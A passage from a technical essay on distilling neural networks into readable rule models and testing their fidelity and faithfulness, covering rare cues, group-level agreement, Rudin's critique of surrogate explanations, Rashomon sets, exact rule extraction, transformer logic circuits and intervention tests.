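The simplest remedy is to give rare inputs more weight in the loss. If each application with the employer code counts 100 times, they make up 9% of the total weight, and testing for the code lowers the weighted KL by 0.21 nats. The predicate then stays in the rules as long as its complexity penalty is below 0.21 nats, and it adds only one literal.

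The weights also distort the probabilities. If the rules still don't test for the code, they give everyone a default probability of 0.136 instead of 0.051. After selecting the rules, one should therefore recompute their outputs with every input counted once.

A larger problem is knowing which inputs to weight. One can fit a rule model, find the inputs on which it disagrees with the network, and fit a second model that gives those inputs more weight. This requires no list of groups or cues. Balagopalan and colleagues tried a similar method with LIME. With neural networks as teachers, it reduced the gaps in fidelity between groups on three of the four datasets, but the reduction was statistically significant only on the income data, and only at the 10% level. For tree students, they repeated records from smaller groups until all groups were equally common. This did not help on most datasets,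 and it considerably widened the gap for the logistic regression teacher on the intensive-care data.

Weighting can't help with a cue that is missing from the transfer set, because there are no examples to weight. If the cue appears in only one application, a heavy weight makes training fit that application, but the resulting rule could test for any unusual detail in it instead of the cue.

### A minimum for every group

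Another option is to require a minimum agreement with the network in each group and look for the smallest rule model that meets it. This is better than requiring equal agreement across groups, which a model can achieve by copying the network less well in the group where agreement is higher.

Requiring a minimum level of agreement in each group also limits fairwashing. If the rules disagree with the network on at most a share $\tau$ of each group, the gap in approval rates under the rules differs from the gap under the network by at most $2\tau$. At 95% agreement in both groups, a ten-point gap can disappear, as in the earlier example. At 99%, the gap can shrink by at most two points.

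The requirement adds predicates wherever the network treats a group differently, even though they may barely improve average fidelity. If the rules add votes, one unpenalised rule that tests for group membership makes the average probability in each group match the network's on the transfer set. This rule adds only one literal but doesn't correct individual predictions within a group.

Checking that each group meets a minimum level of agreement takes a lot of data. Being 95% confident that agreement in a group exceeds 99% requires about 300 held-out members of the group, with no disagreements. If the group makes up 2% of applicants, that takes about 15,000 records. Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups, and Balagopalan and colleagues left these combinations out because the samples would have been too small.

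Setting a minimum agreement rate for each group protects only the groups that someone has named. If the employer code appears on 0.1% of applications in every group, a rule model that ignores it still reaches 99.9% agreement with the network in each.

### Searching for the worst disagreement

Averages can't reveal a rare cue reliably, but a search for the largest disagreement might. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation between two models $f$ and $f_0$ as

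$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two outputs and $\mathcal{C}$ contains every input that the models might conceivably meet, however unlikely. For two decision trees, the calculation is exact and quick. Each tree gives a constant output in each leaf, so it is enough to compare the leaves that overlap. With 20 and 30 leaves, there are at most 600 pairs.

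In one test, Wei and colleagues compared a tree with an additive model of income. The search led to capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, where the additive model gave an oddly low score that may be an artefact of training. Averaging over the data could easily have hidden the low score because the range is so narrow.

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves to compare. If one can only run the network on chosen inputs, the rule model's readability does not improve the bound on the remaining error. Wei and colleagues' bound shrinks roughly as $q^{-1/(v+2)}$ after $q$ queries, where $v$ is larger when near-worst inputs take up more of the input space. If $v$ is 8, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many queries.

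Access to the weights allows exact methods, but they can be slow. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that checking whether a set of rules holds for every input is co-NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, the most common kind. A counterexample is quick to confirm, but proving that none exists probably takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose output reaches 1 only on inputs that solve the puzzle, so the hard case is in effect a network with a hidden cue.

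Searching for counterexamples is often much faster than proving that there are none. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for inputs on which two networks disagree. Its method found such an input within two minutes in 890 of 900 cases, compared with 315 for an earlier method. But each search covered a small region around an input on which the networks were already known to disagree, and finding a rare cue in the whole input space is harder.

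Searching for disagreements doesn't enlarge the rule set, but correcting them does, since each may need its own exception, and some will involve inputs that never occur in practice. A counterexample added to the transfer set also needs extra weight. If it counted as just one of 10,000 inputs, correcting it would lower the average KL by about 0.0003 nats, and even a small penalty per predicate would remove the predicate that corrects it.

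### Handing inputs back to the network

A rule model can also handle only some inputs and leave the rest to the network. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) builds such a system with rule sets, using an objective that balances accuracy, rule complexity and the share of inputs the rules cover. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) calls this share the system's transparency.

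Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, extended an exact rule-list learner so that the user can set a minimum transparency. The combined systems were about as accurate as the network alone, and sometimes more so. One version trains the network first and fits the rules around it, which suits a frozen teacher. The other trains the rules first and then a network that specialises in the remaining inputs, so it can't describe a network already in use.

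Handing inputs back to the network raises fidelity automatically. If the rules cover 80% of inputs and disagree with the network on 2% of those, the whole system agrees with the network on 98.4% of all inputs. The rules can stay short because they skip the difficult cases, but they don't explain the network's output on the other 20%, which may be the cases an auditor cares about most.

This doesn't solve the problem of the employer code either. The rules can hand those applications back only if they recognise them, which takes the same predicate that the penalty removed. While the network remains in use, an alternative is to run both models on every application and record each disagreement. The record will include every application on which the code changes the decision, without adding any literals to the rules. However, it identifies these applications only as they arrive, and someone still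 has to work out what they have in common.

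## Whether matching rules explain the network

A rule model can match a network's probabilities exactly on every recorded input, which is perfect fidelity, and still be unfaithful, meaning that its rules misrepresent what the network relies on to produce its outputs. When two predicates always occur together in the transfer set, agreement on that set cannot show which of them the network relies on.

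### Two predicates that always coincide

Suppose a bank charges a late fee when, and only when, a customer misses a payment. In its records, "missed a payment" and "was charged a late fee" are then both true or both false for every customer. The network gives a default probability of 0.80 to people who missed a payment and 0.10 to everyone else. The distilled rule model is "IF charged a late fee THEN default 0.80; otherwise 0.10". Its KL divergence from the network is zero, but its rule uses a predicate that the network does not use.

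Held-out records from the same bank cannot expose the error, because the two predicates coincide there too. An intervention can. One changes a single predicate in an application, leaves the other alone and runs the frozen network. The table shows four networks that are indistinguishable on the bank's records:

| What the network uses | Both true | Neither true | Missed payment, no fee | Fee, no missed payment |
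|---|---|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| late fee | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| either one | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| both together | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Two queries, one for each of the last two columns, distinguish all four. For an applicant who missed a payment but had the fee waived, the network gives 0.80 and the rule gives 0.10, a divergence of 1.36 nats. The bank would encounter this disagreement if it started to waive fees.

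No applicant in the training data had a fee without a missed payment, so training did not determine how the network treats such an applicant. Two networks trained from different random starts may rely on the two predicates to different degrees. The query therefore shows how this particular network behaves, which may not matter until such applicants appear. Queries cannot separate predicates that mean the same thing, such as "income under 30,000 a year" and "income under 2,500 a month", so a rule is equally right with either one.

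Separating the predicates shows which inputs the output depends on, but not the steps the network takes to compute it. A claim about those steps needs evidence from inside the network.

### Rudin's argument against surrogate explanations

The best-known case against explaining a network with a second model comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It runs roughly as follows:

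1. An explanation, in the usual sense, is a separate model built to reproduce most of the original's behaviour.
2. If it reproduced the original completely, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original.
3. If it does not, it is wrong for some inputs. With 90% agreement it is wrong a tenth of the time, and people who cannot tell when can trust neither the explanation nor the network.
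4. Even a model with almost identical outputs may use completely different features.
5. On structured data with meaningful features, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models from the start. For the fifth step, Rudin cites COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. A list of three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1%.

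COMPAS also illustrates the fourth step. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model fitted to the scores can use race to reproduce them even if COMPAS never uses it directly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes more generally that correlated variables often lead explanation models to depend on different variables from the original.

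The five steps are not equally strong. The second holds only if the perfect copy is also short enough to read. A list of 12,000 rules can match a small network exactly without making anyone's work easier. The third is weaker when the network is frozen and available, because one can run both models on each case and see whether they differ. But agreement on a case does not show that the rule gives the right reason, as in the late-fee example, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which would prevent much confusion and has no drawback.

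One reply is that the person who wants the explanation often cannot replace the network, as when an auditor examines a system that someone else built and runs. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* adds that many real problems are too complicated for short rule lists or sparse regressions. It also cites an argument that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

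This reply does not refute the fourth step, so the auditor still has to find out which predicates the network uses. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) also argues that a company under audit, if it supplies the explanation, can pick whichever of many candidates suits it, and that an examiner would usually do better to test the decisions directly. The paper concerns explanations of single predictions, but fairwashing shows that a company can choose among rule lists in the same way. Rules that the auditor fits independently are still useful for deciding which decisions to test.

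*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that approximate explanations, like scientific models, can be useful as long as people know where they depart from the truth, draw testable predictions from them and state where they apply. A distilled rule model can meet this standard. Its developers might report that the average KL is below 0.01 nats for applicants with at least two years of credit history, that interventions on income and missed payments had the predicted effects, and that nobody has tested the model on other applicants.

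For distilled rules, it seems too strong to say that any correspondence with the network's reasoning is a matter of chance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes this view, which critics hold, and opposes it. If the network's only inputs are ten true-or-false predicates and the transfer set contains all 1,024 combinations, a perfect match establishes which predicates the output depends on. If the transfer set omits some combinations, agreement on those may be due to chance.

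Faithfulness may not matter much if the goal is discovery, because a rule like "people with late fees default more often" can be true of this bank's customers whether or not the network uses the fee.

Readable models may not be quite as self-explanatory as Rudin's remedy assumes, either. *No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that rule-based models need explaining too. A decision tree for "missed a payment OR was evicted" might test missed payments first. An applicant with an eviction and no missed payment would then follow the path "no missed payment AND evicted", although the first condition makes no difference to the answer.

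Much of the dispute comes down to facts about particular cases. Rudin's side would need to show that a readable model does as well as the network on the task at hand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb: if many different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model that performs equally well is more likely to exist. The other side would need to show that replacing the network is impossible or costly, and that the rules' error is known on the inputs that matter, including inputs on which correlated predicates come apart. It would also help to show that people with the rules predict the network better than people who have only seen its outputs. (A distilled rule model that is as accurate as its teacher is evidence for Rudin, since one could then use the rules and retire the network.)

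### Many rule sets with nearly the same KL

Late fees and missed payments give two rule models with the same loss. Real data can give millions. If $L(q)$ is the average KL and $L^*$ the lowest value that any rule model with at most $k$ literals can reach, the set of near-best models is

$$\{\, q : \text{size}(q) \le k, \;\; L(q) \le L^* + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Researchers call this a Rashomon set, after the statistician Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect". *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) defines the set similarly, with classification error as the loss, and enumerates every rule list up to a given length whose loss is within a tolerance of the best one's.

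Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, did this for unordered rule sets that predict "yes" if any rule holds. Their algorithm starts from the empty set and adds one rule at a time. Adding a rule never removes a false positive and always increases the size penalty. So once the false positives and the penalty together exceed the limit, the algorithm can discard that rule set and every larger one built from it. They explored collections of up to 100 million rule sets. When full listing takes too long, they also divide the possible rule sets into random cells and list the contents of one cell, which gives a nearly uniform sample.

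On the COMPAS data, the near-best rule sets had accuracies from 0.56 to 0.65, and the difference in positive predictions between racial groups varied widely. Nine points is a wide range for "near-best", so some of the variation in that difference may come from less accurate models. But Ciaperoni and colleagues also show two rule sets with similar accuracy and very different treatment of race. Someone who fitted and read a single rule set would therefore learn about only one of many near-best models.

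They fitted their rule sets to true labels. Fitting to a frozen network's outputs instead changes what the collection of similarly well-fitting rule sets describes, but does not make it small. If a distilled list uses five predicates and each has two near-duplicates in the data, there are 3⁵ = 243 lists with almost the same KL. Low KL alone is therefore not enough evidence that any one of these lists is the reason for the network's decisions.

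Distillation has an advantage over ordinary learning here because the network can label new inputs. One can search for an input on which the near-best rule models disagree, run the network on it, and discard the models that don't match its output. If the network uses exactly one predicate from each group of three, two queries per group, or ten in all, are enough to find which one. Each query makes one predicate false and keeps the other two, and all the other groups, true. If the network instead blends the three predicates, every candidate will fail to match it on some query.

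Without such queries, one can at least report which predicates appear in all the near-best models and which appear in only some. The resampling and substitution checks described earlier for correlated predicates take less computation. All these tests can show that a predicate is dispensable, but not that the network uses it. For example, if the records of missed payments contain a few typing errors and the records of fees do not, a search may choose the fee in all 100 resamples even though the network uses missed payments.

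### Rules from the weights and activations

The methods so far use only the network's outputs, while others use its weights or the activity of its neurons. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuroLogic, a method that builds rules from hidden neurons. For each class, NeuroLogic finds neurons in a chosen layer that are active for nearly all inputs of that class (95% in one example) and aren't shared with other classes. It then finds the neurons in the layer below that contribute most to them, measured by weight times activation. Each of these neurons gets a threshold, which turns it into a predicate, and the combinations of predicates that occur for the class become its rules.

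In a small network that identifies species of iris, two of the three species had neurons of their own and the third, versicolor, had none. A rule can still identify versicolor by elimination, when the predicates for the other two species are false. A rule model fitted only to the network's outputs could not show that versicolor has no neurons of its own.

A hidden predicate means little until someone connects it to the input. For image networks, Geng and colleagues find the region of the picture where the predicate's neuron responds most strongly, mask it and run the network again. If the predicate switches from true to false, the region matters to that neuron. People then look at the regions from many images and name what they have in common, such as a dog's nose.

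Masking shows that the image affects the neuron, but not that the neuron affects the predicted class. That would require changing the neuron itself. The thresholds are also a weak point because NeuroLogic chooses each one to best separate the class from the others, whereas the next layer uses the neuron's full numerical value and may have no cutoff there.

It is also too easy to find logic in a network if any mapping from its states to logical statements is allowed. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out that without a principled way of choosing the mapping, every network represents every possible body of logical knowledge. The mapping therefore has to be restricted, and then tested on inputs that were not used to choose it.

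### Exact translation

For some networks, the weights determine an exact set of rules. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) translates networks whose inputs are categories, such as colour or size, into such rules. It relies on the ReLU, a common neuron that outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Within any region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function.

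Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Let $r$ be 1 for red and $m$ be 1 for medium or big. After simplification, the two hidden neurons are

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(3r + m - 3), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(r + m - 1)$$

and the answer is "ripe" if $n_1 + n_2 - 1$ is at least zero. For a yellow tomato both neurons are zero, so the sum is −1. For a red one, both equal $m$, so the sum is 1 if the tomato is medium or big and −1 if it is small. The network is exactly "red AND (medium OR big)". NN2Rules does the same for larger networks, layer by layer, by combining the conditions under which each neuron is on.

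Lal and Mithal applied it to networks with only nine hidden neurons, six in one layer and three in the next. They counted the rules for the positive class:

| Data | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules that cover training cases | Fidelity of the shorter list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
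| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists have 100% fidelity on every possible input, including combinations that never occur in the data, so they would correctly show how the network treats a late fee without a missed payment. But 12,802 rules are too many for anyone to read. The lists are this long partly because the method makes every rule test the features in a fixed order, which splits broad rules into narrow ones. A feature can also appear in a rule without affecting the answer, so listing the features in the rules does not show which ones the network relies on.

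Dropping rules that cover no training case barely lowers overall fidelity, but on two datasets the shorter list matches only about half of the network's mistakes, as the last column shows. On the cars data, a tree fitted to the network's outputs with a simplified TREPAN agreed with the network on 95.1% of test cases but on only 38.5% of its errors. The error percentages are consistent with a total of just 13 errors, so they are rough. These errors matter to people who distil a network to debug it.

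Łukasiewicz networks make the exact rules short by restricting the network instead. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 and 1, and defines "$x$ and $y$" as $\max(0, x+y-1)$ and "$x$ or $y$" as $\min(1, x+y)$. A neuron that adds its two inputs and an offset, then clips the result to between 0 and 1, computes "and" when the offset is −1 and "or" when it is 0. If all weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the offsets are suitable, each neuron is a logical connective and the network is a formula. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compares three ways of driving the weights to these values during training.

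This proved restrictive in practice. Across six datasets with ten runs each, only MONK-3, an artificial problem, gave a formula that needed no approximation. The formula was NOT (body shape OR jacket colour), where each name stands for one particular value. The run that produced it was 97.2% accurate, but the ten runs averaged 71.4%. On breast-cancer data, the same training method never reached whole-number weights. The other two methods always did, but their networks generally had to be approximated to become formulas.

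Even an exact reading of a network can be wrong about the network's task. The rule that defines MONK-3 has a second clause, about figures with green jackets and swords, and the formula gets 12 of the 432 test cases wrong because it lacks that clause.

These methods also work only on certain kinds of network. A Łukasiewicz network must acquire its weights during training, and rounding the weights of an ordinary frozen network would produce a different network. d'Avila Garcez and Odense list exact equivalences for wider classes of network, including one between a form of first-order logic and transformers, the networks behind language models. They add that proving a translation exists does not necessarily provide a way to carry it out.

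### Attention networks as predicate circuits

In November 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues converted whole transformers into approximate logic circuits. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* starts from two language models, DistilGPT2 and the first six blocks of BERT, trained to classify text. A block is one round of processing, in which attention heads pass information to each word from selected other words and the rest of the block updates each word's internal state.

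The circuit keeps this layout but replaces the numbers with discrete symbols. Between blocks, each word has one of 64 states, and the special token used to produce the network's answer has one of 16. Short code tables determine which words each head selects. Predicates then record facts such as "head 3 selects at least one word in state 12", and rules of up to six literals determine a word's next state. At the end, each predicate that holds adds whole-number votes to the classes.

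Li and colleagues convert the blocks from the top down. They first define states for the answer token that separate the teacher's classes. At each lower boundary, they then define states that help predict the states above it, so the circuit keeps only distinctions that later steps use. They fit each block on the teacher's internal states. After fitting all six, they refit the rules on the states that the circuit produces, because small errors in the lower blocks give the upper blocks inputs that differ from those used to fit them.

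There are two versions. In "order selection", heads compare integer scores to choose words, while in "rule selection" they follow learned rules. The baseline is a bag of words, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores order. Li and colleagues fitted it to the teacher's labels on the same examples. These are averages over five tasks, worked out from the published scores:

| Model | DistilGPT2: accuracy | DistilGPT2: agreement | BERT: accuracy | BERT: agreement |
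|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78.8% | – | 80.9% | – |
| Circuit, order selection | 70.0% | 73.7% | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| Circuit, rule selection | 65.3% | 67.4% | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| Bag of words | 67.7% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 72.9% |

The better circuit agrees with its teacher only about three points more often than the bag of words does, and the version made most fully of rules agrees less often than the bag of words. On these tests, the circuits' agreement is weak evidence that they capture what attention adds. The evidence is better on 2,000 tweets from other tasks, where the order-selection circuits agreed with their teachers on about 62% and 63% of tweets, compared with 43% and 47% for the bags of words. Fitting the network's internals block by block may help most where the familiar word patterns no longer hold.

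The conversion can also stop early, with the teacher's lower blocks feeding a circuit on top. These are the averages for order selection:

| Blocks converted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2: agreement | 92.6% | 90.2% | 86.2% | 82.6% | 77.1% | 73.7% |
| DistilGPT2: accuracy | 78.9% | 78.3% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| BERT: agreement | 91.6% | 87.8% | 83.7% | 78.8% | 77.6% | 76.1% |
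| BERT: accuracy | 78.5% | 77.0% | 75.0% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 70.9% |

When only the top block of DistilGPT2 was converted to rules, the model was as accurate as before but gave a different answer on 7.4% of inputs. This hybrid is the most faithful version, but it is also the least readable because its rules test states that five unconverted blocks still compute.

Li and colleagues prove that the errors of the blocks add up instead of compounding. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the share of inputs on which block $m$, given the intended states, fails to produce the states that the next block needs, and count the final vote as one more step. Then

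$$\Pr[\text{wrong class}] \;\le\; \sum_m \epsilon_m$$

If no step fails on an input, each one passes the intended states to the next and the answer is right. So a wrong answer requires at least one failure, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates $\epsilon_m$. If six blocks and a vote each fail on 3% of inputs, the circuit is wrong on at most 21%. The bound may be loose in practice, because a single wrong state anywhere in a text counts as a failure. The paper does not report the individual $\epsilon_m$, but the measured agreement falls fairly steadily, without the collapse that compounding errors could cause.

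Fitting the circuit only on examples that the teacher classifies correctly is the choice that matters most for faithfulness. Li and colleagues reason that a small circuit's few distinctions should not be used to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. For DistilGPT2 on classifying the emotion in tweets, this removed 225 of 3,257 training tweets. In a single run with order selection, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.3% and agreement fell from 72.0% to 71.0%. On tweets from other tasks, agreement fell from 64.6% to 62.3%.

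That is a sensible trade for a replacement, but it weakens the circuit as an explanation. On the remaining examples, the teacher's class is the true class, so the circuit learns nothing specific to this teacher from the final answers. It can learn that only from the teacher's internal states and attention patterns. The teacher was wrong on 25.3% of test tweets, and the published averages imply that the circuit repeated between 13% and 57% of those errors. For at least four in ten of the misread tweets, the circuit would give an auditor the wrong explanation of the network's error.

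The method's design also gives the circuit the late-fee problem. If two predicates both hold in at least 95% of the cases where either does, the method merges them and keeps the more common one, even if the teacher uses the other. When it simplifies a rule, it allows either output for combinations that never occur in the data, so the circuit's behaviour on those combinations depends partly on which expression is shortest.

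Li and colleagues say, correctly, that a reading of the circuit is exact for every decision the circuit makes. For the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", the strongest votes for sadness come from predicates about "exhausted", which shares a code with "alone", and "cry", which shares one with "bad". This account is easy to understand, although 61 predicates held in that decision and the full circuit contains about 228,000 literals. It doesn't show whether the teacher also treats "exhausted" and "alone" alike, but one could test that by changing the teacher's internal states.

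### Interventions on internal states

Language model research has met the same problem with transcoders. A transcoder is a readable stand-in for part of a network, trained to reproduce that part's outputs through a small number of active features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching outputs tests behaviour, so two mechanisms that behave alike in the tests count as equally faithful, even if the stand-in's readable parts correspond to nothing in the original.

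This inference is still common. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that a certain type of circuit was absent from the smallest of four language models. It searched for the circuit using a stand-in that matched the model's top prediction on 98.7% of tokens, and concludes that a poor stand-in cannot explain the absence. High agreement makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the stand-in might reach the same predictions without the circuit.

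A stricter test is to compare slopes, or how the outputs respond to small changes in the input. Sawant and Krejčí describe a proposal to penalise a transcoder when its slopes differ from the original's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well the slopes aligned for six transcoders of Google's Gemma 3 models. In late layers, nearly all of the alignment came from transcoder features that are close copies of single neurons in the original. Crisp rules have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the equivalent test for them is to flip a predicate and compare how the rule model's output and the network's output change.

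A network with a known mechanism allows a direct check of whether matching rules explain it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) builds a network whose correct components are known in advance. A transcoder, which learns the mapping from input to output, recovered these components considerably better than a method that only reconstructs the outputs. A similar test for rule distillation could start with a network that provably uses missed payments, train the student on data in which late fees coincide with missed payments, and check which predicate the student picks.

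For an ordinary frozen network, the most direct test swaps internal states between inputs. Return to the lending network that gives default probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95 to applicants 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the digits stand for a missed payment and low income. Suppose someone claims that a certain group of neurons represents "missed a payment" and that the network combines it with income as the rules say. The test has three steps:

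1. Run the network on applicant 10, who missed a payment, and record the activity of those neurons.
2. Run it on applicant 01, who did not, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded values.
3. Compare the output with the rules' prediction for someone with a missed payment and a low income, 0.95.

If the neurons carried a finished risk score instead of the predicate, the output would be 0.60, the first applicant's value. If the network did not use these neurons, the output would stay at 0.10. Because 0.95 differs from both, the result distinguishes the three possibilities. A good experiment repeats this over many pairs and also swaps the same number of unrelated neurons, which should have no such effect.

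Passing this test would justify saying that, on similar inputs, these neurons carry the predicate and the network uses it as the rule describes. Other neurons might carry the same information as a backup, and the network may work differently on other kinds of input. The result is also weaker evidence if someone tried thousands of groups of neurons and reported the one that worked, so researchers should choose the neurons using one set of inputs and test them on another. A failed test may only mean that the claim named the wrong neurons. But if the rules keep predicting the effects of swaps that weren't used to fit them, their match with the network probably isn't due to coincidence in the data.
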